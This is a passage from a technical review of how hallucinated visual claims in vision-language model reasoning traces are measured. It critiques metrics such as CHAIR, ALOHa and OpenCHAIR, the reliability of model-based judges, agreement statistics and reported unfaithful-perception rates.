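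But the reason may be the order in which models mention things rather than the length of the text. A VLM usually describes large, obvious objects before small ones. When Chen, Yang and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, the hallucinations appeared earlier, and position became a much worse predictor. Reasoning traces follow a different order, because the question determines what the model looks for, and they may return to an object several times, so we can't assume that their errors are distributed like those in captions.

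An audit should therefore report the error rate per claim separately for different parts of the trace, such as each fifth. It can also group claims by claim number, but only long traces have a 60th claim, and long traces may come from harder questions. A fair comparison of early and late claims has to use the same traces for both. CHAIR_S is still useful for finding how many traces would need a correction, as long as the audit also reports the number of claims per trace.

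### Scoring the thinking and the answer separately

Some models mark where their thinking ends and their answer begins, so each part can be scored separately. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* with R1-Onevision-7B, a VLM that writes out its reasoning. They gave it the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail," applied the default version of CHAIR to both parts of each response, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

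The correlation between the hallucination rates of the thinking and the answer was above 0.96. Ma and colleagues also report an *R*² above 0.92, but for a straight-line fit that is the square of the correlation, so it isn't additional evidence. They then measured how the model divides its attention between the image and the thinking as it writes the answer, and found that the image received less than 4%. They conclude that hallucinations begin in the thinking and spread to the answer through attention.

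This may well be true, but the task makes the correlation hard to interpret. The prompt asks for a description, and the thinking is likely to contain one already. If the thinking describes a kitchen with an oven that isn't in the image, the answer will probably mention the oven too. If the prompt asked how many chairs there are, the answer might be just a number, with no mention of the oven. We therefore can't infer from the correlation of 0.96 how often a false claim in a reasoning trace leads to a wrong answer.

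Some of the correlation would probably appear even if the model copied nothing from its thinking into its answer. A blurry or crowded picture can cause errors in both, and an object the annotators overlooked will count as a hallucination in both. A more direct test would be to remove a false object from the thinking, have the model write the answer again, and check whether the object is gone.

Kong and colleagues also scored the thinking and the answer separately, using models already trained to reduce hallucination. The thinking had a higher CHAIR_S than the answer, and the full response's score was closer to that of the thinking. This closeness is partly due to how the metric works. A full response contains a hallucinated object whenever either part does, so its CHAIR_S can't be lower than that of the thinking. When the thinking contained no hallucinated objects, neither did the answer.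 This is consistent with errors spreading from the thinking to the answer, but also with the answer summarizing the thinking and adding nothing.

The two teams report different scores for R1-Onevision-7B before any changes to the model.

| | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 23.2% | 9.4% |
| Kong and colleagues | 36.7% | 7.6% |

The model did worse on CHAIR_S but better on CHAIR_I in Kong and colleagues' test than in Ma and colleagues'. Longer texts in Kong and colleagues' test would produce this pattern. If errors were independent, the scores would imply about three object mentions per text for Ma and colleagues and about six for Kong and colleagues. The true numbers are probably higher because errors tend to cluster. One team may have scored both the thinking and the answer, and the other only the answer. The images probably also differed, since Kong and colleagues'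 CHAIR_S values are all consistent with a set of 300 texts, while those in Ma and colleagues' main comparison are consistent with a set of 500.

### Associative passages

Ma and colleagues also examined where in the thinking hallucinations occur. They divided the thinking into segments and classified each segment as "normal" or "divergent", depending on how associative it was. GPT-5 generated the initial labels, and three graduate-level annotators verified them. Divergent segments had about five times the average hallucination rate of normal ones. Ma and colleagues don't report how many segments there were or how often the annotators agreed.

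A model plausibly invents more when it follows associations, but the factor of five could be too high for two reasons. First, the labels may not be independent of the errors. If the people checking them could see the image, a sentence about an absent object would look like an association because the object is absent. Second, the default version of CHAIR counts hypothetical objects, such as the shoppers in the fruit store description, as claims. Mentions of such objects are associative almost by definition, so they should be much more common in divergent segments. Counting only asserted objects would show how much of the difference remains.

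Another experiment gives some support to the idea that these passages matter. Ma and colleagues developed a score called visual entropy, which estimates how uncertain the model is about which part of the image a word relates to. They used it to detect divergent steps during generation and steer the model away from words with high entropy. In PixelReasoner-7B, another reasoning VLM, steering only in the detected steps lowered CHAIR_S from 22.0% to 15.4%, while steering only in the other steps lowered it to 21.8%. Steering in the detected steps also raised accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of math questions about images, from 62.6% to 64.0%, so the model's reasoning didn't seem to suffer. But the results don't include object recall. The model may have made fewer false claims, or it may have mentioned fewer objects overall, and the default CHAIR score would fall in both cases.

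### Metrics without a fixed object list

Researchers began replacing CHAIR's word list with language models in 2024. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to extract the visible objects from a caption, along with attributes such as "purple". It ignores objects that the caption marks as uncertain, as in "there may be a Frisbee". The reference objects come from human captions and an object detector. ALOHa pairs the caption's objects with reference objects by similarity in meaning, so calling a dog a wolf scores higher than calling it a potato. If a caption says "fork or knife", only one of the two needs to match. The lowest similarity becomes the score for the whole caption.

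According to its abstract, ALOHa correctly identifies "13.6% more" hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a new test set. This is a difference in percentage points, since ALOHa picked out the right object in 20.3% of captions with a hallucination and CHAIR in 6.7%. Both figures are low partly because the set includes errors that aren't about objects, such as wrong verbs. On images with objects outside COCO's classes, ALOHa reached 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%. But on COCO captions in which someone had replaced one object with a similar one, CHAIR reached 79.0% and ALOHa 40.0%. A fixed list works well for the objects on it, so it is still a reasonable choice for existence claims about COCO images if the auditor also records status.

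ALOHa's handling of uncertain objects would help with traces, but its scoring would cause two problems. It scores a whole text by its lowest object similarity, which will usually be lower among 60 objects than among 10, so the score depends on length, much as CHAIR_S does. Similarity scoring can also miss a false claim. In one of Petryk and colleagues' examples, a hallucinated electric guitar gets a high score because the reference contains an acoustic guitar.

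OpenCHAIR, also from 2024, has its own benchmark of synthetic images. A text-to-image model produced them from captions with a wider range of objects than COCO's, as the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains. A language model labels each object in a new caption as real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026), which uses OpenCHAIR to test a method for reducing hallucination, gives the formula as

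*C*_O = hallucinated objects / (hallucinated objects + real objects)

Uncertain objects are counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. If the language model were uncertain about the oven in the kitchen trace, *C*_O would be 0/4, the same as for a trace that never mentioned an oven. An auditor who uses this formula should also report the number of uncertain objects.

None of these metrics has replaced CHAIR, and all of them were made for captions. *MM-THEBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark designed for the thinking of reasoning models. It checks each step for hallucinations and classifies them as errors of knowledge, perception or reasoning. Each question comes with a list of required steps. An audit could use such a list to measure recall better than CHAIR does, because the list would include the cup that the question is about and leave out the bowl. However, the evaluation is highly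 automated, so its results depend on how well the automatic grader recognizes false steps.

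## Vision-language models as judges of visual claims

A VLM judge needs no annotations and can be applied to any type of claim. But it can misread an image just as the model that generated the trace can, so an auditor has to check the judge too.

### Labeling a trace step by step

Uppaal and colleagues give the judge the image and a single prompt that contains the question and the trace. The judge then does the following:

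1. It briefly describes the image.
2. It divides the trace into sentences.
3. It labels each sentence as perception or reasoning.
4. It labels each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) comes from these labels:

UPR = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

Uppaal and colleagues pool the step counts over a whole dataset. The trace about the two solutions has two perception steps, one of which contains a wrong count, so it adds 2 to the denominator and 1 to the numerator.

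Mistakes in step 3 can change the UPR even if every verdict in step 4 is right. Suppose a set of traces has 20 perception steps, 3 of them unfaithful, for a UPR of 15%. If the judge labels 5 of the faithful steps as reasoning, the UPR rises to 3 in 15, or 20%. If it instead labels the 3 unfaithful steps as reasoning, the UPR falls to zero.

The prompt has no "can't tell" option, so the judge has to call a claim about a blurred sign either faithful or unfaithful. It also has no field for a claim's status, such as hedged or retracted. The judge can mark a false denial as unfaithful, but it has to label a hedged claim like "it might hold some grapes" as either perception or reasoning, and it has to treat a false claim that the trace later retracts like any other unfaithful step.

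The description in step 1 is supposed to make the judge look at the image before it evaluates the text. But the prompt already contains the trace, so the description may repeat some of the trace's claims. An auditor could avoid this by requesting the description in a separate call that leaves out the trace.

### Comparison with human annotators

Uppaal and colleagues tested their judges on the 300 traces that two members of the team had labeled by hand. ThinkLite-VL, a 7B reasoning model, generated these traces for questions from the benchmark MMEvalPro, 100 from each of its three sources (MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista). The table shows how well the annotators' counts of perception steps and unfaithful steps in each trace agreed with the counts from the judges' labels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

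| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps | MMMU only | ScienceQA only | MathVista only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.82 or 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The last three columns are for unfaithful steps. Claude 4 Sonnet has two values for MMMU because Uppaal and colleagues report 0.82 in their comparison of judges and 0.70 in their comparison of prompts, apparently for the same prompt. The 0.82 may be a copying error, since both of Claude 4 Sonnet's MMMU figures in the comparison of judges match Qwen's exactly.

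The three stronger judges were much better at identifying perception steps than unfaithful ones, probably because the wording of a sentence is usually enough to show whether it describes the image, while checking whether it is true requires the image itself. Judges also seem to do well on other tasks that need only text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to judge whether the conclusion of a trace matched its final answer. All three agreed in 92.3% of cases on one benchmark and 94.2% on another.

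The measure of agreement is an intraclass correlation (ICC), in a version called ICC(3,1). For two raters whose counts are *x* and *y*, it equals

ICC = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*))

The covariance in the numerator measures how closely the two raters' counts rise and fall together across traces, and the variances measure how much each rater's counts vary.

Uppaal and colleagues consider values above 0.6 acceptable and cite a guideline for this threshold. But Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They suggest calling values between 0.5 and 0.75 moderate, and all three of the stronger judges fall in that range. They also recommend reporting a confidence interval, which Uppaal and colleagues don't do. With 300 traces, the 95% interval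 around 0.69 would extend about 0.06 in each direction, so Claude 4 Sonnet's lead over the other two could easily be due to chance.

### What the coefficient hides

ICC(3,1) is unaffected by a constant difference between raters, so a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient can still get a high score. Suppose four traces have five perception steps each, and a human finds 0, 1, 2 and 3 unfaithful steps in them. If the judge finds 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ICC is a perfect 1, but the UPR is 50% according to the judge and 30% according to the human. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend also calculating a version that measures absolute agreement. If it is clearly lower than ICC(3,1), the raters differ systematically.

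The comparison also uses counts per trace and doesn't match individual steps. If the human marks only the second sentence as unfaithful and the judge marks only the fifth, they count as agreeing because both totals are 1.

When false steps are rare, a few bad traces can determine the ICC. Both annotators found an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps per trace, but one trace had 8. If 90 of 100 traces have no false steps, 9 have one each, and one has 8, a judge that finds only the 8 in the bad trace gets an ICC of 0.94, although it misses 9 of the 10 traces with errors. If instead 10 traces have one false step each and the other 90 have none, a judge that finds 7 of the false steps and wrongly flags one step in each of 3 error-free traces gets only 0.67. This judge has the lower ICC even though it finds 70% of the false steps, compared with 47% for the first.

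An ICC of 0.69 for unfaithful steps therefore doesn't show how many false steps Claude 4 Sonnet missed or how many true ones it flagged. Counting those errors would require the annotators to label individual steps. An auditor could then calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of false steps it flags) and specificity (the share of true steps it passes).

The appendix also doesn't report how well the two annotators agreed with each other. It gives only their averages, and annotators with equal averages can still disagree about many traces. It is also unclear whether Uppaal and colleagues compared the judge with each annotator separately or, as one passage suggests, calculated one coefficient for all three raters. If they calculated one coefficient, 0.69 would be roughly the average of three correlations, including the one between the two humans. If the humans' correlation was 0.9, the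 judge's average correlation with them would then be only about 0.59.

*SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark for spatial reasoning, reports agreement on the faithfulness of reasoning of 0.443 between humans, 0.488 between the judge and an individual human, and 0.574 between the judge and the human consensus. The judge did about as well as could be expected, given how much the humans disagreed. If two humans had agreed at 0.9, the same judge scores would be weak. Humans should agree more on claims about counts or printed text than on a general rating of faithfulness, so auditors can require higher agreement from a judge of those claims.

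Uppaal and colleagues also tried several prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet. Agreement on unfaithful steps was 0.66 without the image description and 0.69 with it, then fell to 0.65 when the judge also had to give a rationale for each label. They suspect that the rationales made the task too complex, but the differences are small, and on MMMU the rationales made no difference. They also tried adding bounding boxes from GroundingDINO but dropped them because they were too noisy to help.

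### The detector comparison

Uppaal and colleagues also needed a detector to flag unfaithful steps for the model to rewrite. They took 1,200 examples from MMEvalPro, kept 500 for tuning, and compared five methods on traces from ThinkLite-VL. Three methods use the model's internal activations, the fourth ("prompting") asks for a verdict in words, and the fifth uses a separate, stronger VLM.

| Method | F1 on faithful steps | F1 on unfaithful steps |
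|---|---|---|
| kNN | 67.5 | 8.9 |
| HaloScope | 91.5 | 14.9 |
| SAPLMA | 74.9 | 25.4 |
| Prompting | 84.8 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.6 | 97.8 |

The methods based on the 7B model did badly on unfaithful steps. For comparison, if 10% of steps are unfaithful, a detector that flags every step gets an F1 of 18. The test set covers mainly the first two steps of each trace, and the problem may be worse in later steps. For a simple classifier trained on activations from these early steps, AUROC (a measure of how well it separates faithful from unfaithful steps) was about 10 points lower on the rest of the trace.

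Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 97.8 measures its agreement with labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, so it doesn't establish near-perfect detection. In the human comparison, each model scored below 0.7 on unfaithful steps. If the two models agree almost perfectly with each other but only moderately with people, they probably make many of the same mistakes. We can't calculate how many, because one test used counts over whole traces and the other used individual early steps.

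The same labels affect the scores of the 7B methods. When a method disagreed with Claude 4 Sonnet and was right, its answer counted as an error. Such cases probably don't explain most of the gap, but the methods' real performance is uncertain too.

### Three question formats

The human comparison covered only traces with at most 17 steps. Many caption-bridged traces are much longer, and a judge that has to label a hundred sentences in one response may label them less accurately. An auditor can instead ask the judge about one claim at a time, or for a single score for the whole trace.

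| Format | What the judge returns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | A type and a verdict for each sentence | The judge has the context, so it knows what "it" refers to | The judge reads the whole argument and may trust it |
| One yes/no question per claim | A verdict on one detail | The result shows exactly which detail is wrong | It needs an extractor and many calls |
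| A score from 0 to 10 | One number per trace | It takes one short call | The score can't be converted into a share of false claims |

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* makes the case for short questions. In one of its examples, a VLM describes a living room with a potted plant that doesn't exist. When asked "Is there a potted plant in the image?", the same model correctly answers "No". The researchers manually checked 100 such answers from each of two 7B models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these shares of the answers were right:

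| Type of claim | Right when the answer was "No" | Right when the answer was "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

These figures are high for a small, old model, but based on few answers. If the 100 questions were evenly divided, each percentage would come from about 17 answers and could be off by 10 to 20 points. The manual check also has no matching figure for long descriptions, so it doesn't directly show that short answers are more accurate. There is some indirect evidence that they are. When the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer descriptions that agreed with its own short answers, its hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, which would be hard to explain if the short answers weren't usually right.

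The wording of the question also affects the judge's verdict. "Are the apples red?" gives the judge the trace's claim, and a judge biased toward yes will pass it. "What color are the apples?" doesn't suggest an answer, and a language model can compare the reply with the claim. Open questions like this work for attributes, counts and text, but not for existence, because "Where is the pear?" implies that there is one.

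The judge also needs a way to mark a claim as undetermined. However, when Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option to multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of VLMs tended to fall, so models sometimes choose such an option when they could have answered correctly. This matters less in an audit than in a benchmark, because a person can check the undecided claims.

*μCRASP* (Dutta and Aditya, 2026) scores whole traces to test whether a VLM still reasons well after pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. The main score, from 0 to 10, comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compares the trace with a reference trace. The paper lists the image among the judge's inputs, but GPT-3.5-Turbo accepts only text, so it can't have checked any claim against the image.

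GPT-4o, which does get the image, checks for visual errors. It gives each trace a grounding score, where higher is better, and a hallucination score, where lower is better. After half of the model had been pruned, the average grounding and hallucination scores were 8.6 and 1.8 for the proposed method and 1.9 and 8.6 for the worst competitor. For all five methods, the two scores add up to between 10.4 and 10.7, so the hallucination score is almost exactly the grounding score reversed and probably adds little information.

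A hallucination score of 1.8 could mean one serious error or several small ones. GPT-4o is also prompted to penalize repetitive and illogical text, so a trace can get a worse score without containing more false visual claims. Dutta and Aditya report that two people inspected some of the traces and agreed well with the main score, but they give no figures. An average of separate checks, such as Li and colleagues' FaithEvi score, at least lets an auditor identify the object that lowered it.

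A simple pass or fail for a whole text can work well if the criterion is clear. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether descriptions of visual puzzles correctly identified the visual elements, the panel layout and the answer options. It agreed with human labels on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, with a Cohen's κ of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that passes and fails were about equally common. If only 10% of the items were false, as may be true of the claims in a trace, the same 92.8% agreement would give a κ of only about 0.6, and a judge that passed every item would reach 90% agreement.

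### Judges that don't use the image

Some evaluations do not give the judge the image. The judge in *MM-THEBench* rates perception steps from the text alone, which the paper lists as a limitation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests judges with and without the image on detecting "mirages", in which a VLM receives invalid visual evidence but answers as if it had seen something. On a sample of 420 answers, the judge with the image reached a κ of 0.628 against human labels, and the judge without it reached 0.468. Both found about 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the flags were correct with the image and 48% without it.

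Before any extra training, the original model produced mirages in 39.4% of its answers, according to people. The judge with the image reported 44.8%, and the one without it reported 74.1%. The image clearly helped, but the judge that had it still flagged too many answers and ranked two of the retrained models as worse than the original, whereas people ranked the original as worst.

A judge can also ignore an image it is given. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gives an example in which the judge praises a calculation although the image that should contain the numbers is missing. In another, the image has been replaced with a picture of elephants, and the judge doesn't flag the mismatch. Any audit can easily test for this by running the judge a second time with the wrong images. If it still passes most of the claims, its verdicts depend mainly on the text.

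### Misperception and misplaced trust

A judge may pass a false claim because it misreads the image, or because it relies on the text even when it can read the image correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct responses to questions about images and changed a visual detail, such as a color, a count or a position, but kept the reasoning fluent. The judge then scored both versions. It made an error if it did not score the correct version higher, so a tie seems to count as an error.

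They also asked the judge directly about the visual detail. If it answered incorrectly, they attributed the error to misperception. If it answered correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response, they attributed the error to the influence of the text.

| Judge | Preferred the correct response | Misperceived the image | Saw correctly but trusted the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
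| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Each judge answered correctly when asked directly in more than half of the cases it got wrong. This is probably the best evidence for checking claims one at a time. We can't calculate the total benefit, though, because the table doesn't show how often a judge preferred the correct response but would have failed the direct question. Some correct direct answers may also have been lucky guesses. Perception-Judge-Flex-7B, which Park and colleagues trained on pairs like these, made fewer errors of both kinds, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

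When Park and colleagues damaged both the reasoning and the visual detail, the untrained judges picked the correct response more than 80% of the time. When they changed only the visual detail, the judges' accuracy was over 10 points lower. The judges seem to treat bad reasoning as a sign of a bad response. Caption-bridged traces rarely provide this sign, because a strong text-only model can reason well from a wrong description. For example, if the captioner reports five red cylinders when there are four, the arithmetic based on that count will still be correct.

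Misperception is probably worse for some types of claim than for others. In the manual check of short questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right about existence much more often than about attributes and relations. That check grouped counts with attributes, so it gives no separate accuracy for counts. Small objects should be difficult too, since even COCO's human annotators missed many of them. An auditor should therefore measure a judge's accuracy separately for each type of claim, because a judge that is excellent at detecting mentions of objects that aren't in the image may be of little use for checking claims about a bar chart.

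*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) held the image, question and answer constant and found that adding a plausible explanation changed the judges' verdicts. Ordinary explanations had about the same average effect as deliberately persuasive ones, so a trace can mislead a judge even if nobody wrote it to do so. The paper distinguishes two effects: an explanation can make a judge more willing to accept any claim, true or false, or it can make the judge worse at telling true from false. An auditor could counter the first effect by requiring more confidence before passing a claim, but no threshold can restore the information lost in the second.

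VLMs that answer questions are also easy to mislead with text. Zhao and colleagues added a misleading caption to the question or began the model's reasoning with a false statement, and accuracy dropped substantially in open models, including Vision-R1. Correct captions raised accuracy. Adding "I could be wrong" to a misleading caption made the drop smaller, and closed models were more robust overall. A judge may not be misled to the same degree, because its prompt tells it to look for errors. Shi and colleagues' swap experiment gives some reason to hope that it would be misled less, because their models noticed far more swaps when a user asked them to look again than when the models themselves had said they would.

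### Judges with the same blind spots

Agreement among several judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a paper on satellite and aerial images, rates each judge by its agreement with a label based on the other judges. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max had a κ above 0.80, while Gemini-3-pro had 0.57. Gemini may be the worst judge, or it may be right where the others are wrong. A human spot check ranked the judges in the same order, which favors the first explanation, but the agreement scores alone couldn't have shown which explanation was correct.

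A judge may also share errors with the model that produced the text. In *VRIQ*, GPT-5.2 wrote the first drafts of the reference descriptions and then served as the judge, so the researchers added Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge from another model family. Dutta and Aditya chose GPT-3.5-Turbo for their main score partly because it hadn't written the reference traces, but they used GPT-4o, which had written them, to judge hallucinations.

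In the study by Uppaal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged traces from ThinkLite-VL, which was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model in the same family. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 0.66 on unfaithful steps, but this does not rule out bias from the family relationship, because ICC(3,1) would not have shown whether Qwen was slightly lenient toward every trace.

For caption-bridged traces, it matters most that the judge is independent of the captioner. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the image descriptions for Vision-R1, so if it judged those traces it could accept its own mistakes, just as a reused detector would. GPT-4o would be a poor choice for VLAA-Thinking for the same reason. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is otherwise an attractive judge because it is open and did about as well as the Claude models in the human comparison.

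### Testing a judge with planted errors

An auditor can estimate how many false claims a judge catches by planting some in the traces. *MMErroR* (2026) contains reasoning chains that each have exactly one error, in visual perception, reasoning, knowledge or understanding the question. The model has to find the error and identify its type. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) plants errors in chains that still end in the correct answer, and the judge has to prefer the clean version. This second test is the closest match to a filtered training set, where nearly every trace has a correct answer.

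An auditor can do the same with claims from the dataset under audit. Suppose people confirm that 100 claims are true, and the auditor changes a detail in 50 of them, for example from "two apples" to "three apples". If the judge flags 40 of the altered claims and passes 45 of the others, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. People should check the altered claims too, because a change doesn't always make a claim false. If the picture shows a teal bowl, both "blue" and "green" may be acceptable.

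Sensitivity measured on planted errors probably overstates the judge's sensitivity to real ones. An auditor picks the details to change more or less at random, but a captioner makes mistakes where the image is hard to read, and those places are often hard for the judge too. It is better to include false claims that people have found in real traces. Uppaal and colleagues' annotators counted 0.6 unfaithful steps per trace, and at that rate people would have to read about 170 traces to collect 100.

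## Hallucination rates measured so far

"Hallucination rate" can mean the share of false claims in synthetic training traces, the share of false claims in the traces a trained model writes, or the share of wrong answers on a perception test. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

*HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the unit matters. A VLM adding up the dots on five ladybugs counts 2, 4, 3, 6 and 7 and answers 22. The correct counts are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, which make 19. Three of the five counts are false, so this part of the trace has a UPR of 60%, while a test of final answers would record one wrong answer. If the model had instead counted one dot too many on one ladybug and one too few on another, its answer would have been right despite two false counts.

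### Training traces

None of the six steps used to build VLAA-Thinking compares a visual claim with the image, so the process can't produce a rate of false claims. Chen and colleagues instead report how many questions the pipeline kept. It kept about 80% of those from both CLEVR-Math and DocVQA (scanned documents), compared with 89% from Math PUMA (math problems) and 39% from ALLaVA-LAION (open-ended questions). Poor captions could lower the share kept, but so could hard questions or a verifier that had trouble matching open-ended answers.

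Chen and colleagues also measured how training on the traces affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8% on six math benchmarks before SFT, 21.6% after SFT on 25,000 examples and 12.7% after SFT on all 126,000. As with their 7B model, these results don't show whether false visual claims caused the drop.

Chen and colleagues used two small VLMs to score every example by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. They put the highest-scoring examples in the smaller set of 25,000 because they expected harder examples to teach more. But if the VLMs had the images, false claims about those images should also have raised the scores, so the smaller set may have a higher share of false claims than the full one. An audit could test this by checking a sample of claims from each set.

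Chen and colleagues excluded traces with "aha moments", where the writer stops and reconsiders, from the SFT part of VLAA-Thinking and used those questions for RL. The SFT traces should therefore contain few retractions, which makes them easier to audit because a count of asserted false claims would miss little. The same count would miss more in LongPerceptualThoughts, which includes wrong openings on purpose.

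We can't estimate the hallucination rate of caption-bridged traces from the UPR of trained models. Caption-bridged traces could contain more errors, because a text-only reasoner can't see the image, while the models with a published UPR could. But they could also contain fewer, because the captions in VLAA-Thinking come from GPT-4o, which probably reads many images better than a 7B model does.

### Unfaithful steps in model outputs

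Uppaal and colleagues measured the UPR of four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about visual details that VLMs often miss. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the traces, and its agreement with people on unfaithful steps was moderate.

| Model | Further training | UPR | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | RL | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | RL | 8.2% | 41.3% |
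| ThinkLite-VL | RL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | SFT and RL | 11.8% | 50.7% |

If these traces average about 3.3 perception steps, as the hand-labeled ones did, each UPR is based on about 1,000 steps and has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points. The difference between Ocean-R1 and ThinkLite-VL is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the difference between MM-Eureka and OpenVLThinker is probably real. OpenVLThinker is the only one of the four models that went through SFT. We would expect it to have a high UPR if training on example traces leads models to make false claims, but one model is weak evidence, and the four also differ in their training data.

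UPR seems to depend more on the task than on the model. ThinkLite-VL had a UPR of 8.4% on MMVP, 13.4% on the perception questions in MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers that come from language habits rather than the image. The rates differ by a factor of 2.6 between tasks and 1.7 between models, so a UPR is of little use without the name of the benchmark.

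The hand-labeled traces provide a rough check on the judge, Claude 4 Sonnet. The annotators counted an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps per trace, and 3.2 or 3.4 perception steps, which implies a UPR of about 18%. The judge's labels gave 13.4% for the same model and benchmark. The judge may be too lenient, but its figure covers only perception questions, so the two sets of questions differ. The average of 0.6 is also rounded and could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so the human figure could be between 16% and 20%.

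An average of 0.6 unfaithful steps per trace also means that at most about 60% of these traces contain at least one. The true share must be lower, because some traces had several.

### Answer accuracy and unfaithful steps

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that answer accuracy doesn't track the faithfulness of the reasoning. Some of their example traces misdescribe the image but still reach the right answer, and one describes the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. On MMVP, the model with the highest UPR also had the highest accuracy, and the model with the lowest UPR had the lowest accuracy.

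The conclusion is very likely right, but the MMVP accuracies are odd. Each question in MMVP has two options, so guessing should get about half of them right, yet three of the four models scored well below 50%. The accuracies seem to count single questions, since 35.0% is exactly 105 of 300 questions and isn't a possible score on 150 pairs. So the low numbers don't seem to come from MMVP's usual scoring, which gives credit only when a model gets both questions in a pair right. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't match many of the answers to an option. If SFT had made OpenVLThinker better at using the expected format, its accuracy would be higher even if it read the images no better than the others.

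The UPR on MMVP also looks low given how many answers were wrong. With 3.3 perception steps per trace, a UPR of 8.4% means an average of 0.28 unfaithful steps per trace, so at most 28% of ThinkLite-VL's traces contain one. But 65% of its answers were wrong, so at least 37% of traces had a wrong answer even though the judge found nothing false in the description of the image. Bad reasoning and unreadable answers may account for many of these. The judge may also have missed errors, since MMVP's images are hard for VLMs.

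ThinkLite-VL's results on other benchmarks support the conclusion without relying on MMVP. Its accuracy was 78.7% on MMEvalPro and 55.3% on HallusionBench, and it also had fewer unfaithful steps on MMEvalPro. But its answer error rate was roughly twice as high on HallusionBench (44.7% versus 21.3%), while its UPR was about two thirds higher.

When Uppaal and colleagues had the models rewrite the steps that a detector flagged, OpenVLThinker's UPR fell by about four fifths, but its accuracy on MMVP dropped by 3 points. The other three models' accuracy rose by 0.4 to 6.6 points. Correcting a description can help a model answer, but the change in accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the description was wrong.

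### Perception errors in failed responses

Wang and colleagues studied why a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, fails when it writes long traces. They randomly sampled 20 wrong responses from each of 24 benchmarks, about 480 in total, and annotators compared each response with the correct answer to identify its main failure. The model was a baseline trained with RL but without the questions that HopChain generates.

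Wang and colleagues found that perception errors were the largest group and reasoning errors the second largest. They show the shares in a chart, which The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team built HopChain to fix how AI vision models fall* reports as 64.9% perception errors and 27.8% logic errors. The remaining 7.3% covers missing knowledge, hallucination and everything else. The article isn't fully reliable on numbers, since it gives 60,000 to 80,000 training questions per model where Wang and colleagues give 6,000 to 8,000. But its percentages fit the order in the paper.

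"Hallucination" is a separate and apparently small category here. The miscounted ladybug dots are classed as a perception error, but an audit of visual claims would class them as hallucinated. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the "hallucination" category alone that false claims about images are rare in these responses.

Perception errors can also be hard to distinguish from reasoning errors. In one example, three pictures show a blue car backing into a parking space, and the model concludes that it is leaving. The annotation classifies this as a reasoning error, on the grounds that the model perceived the car's positions correctly. But the trace describes the car in the top picture as already parked, which is false if the car has not yet entered the space. An auditor checking only that sentence would probably mark it as a false visual claim.

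The 64.9% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often traces contain perception errors. The sample excludes responses that contain a false claim but reach the right answer. A response with five false claims counts once, and a false claim doesn't count at all if the annotator considered another failure more important. The sample also weights every benchmark equally, so DocVQA, where the model got 96% of answers right, contributed as many responses as ZeroBench, where it got 4% right.

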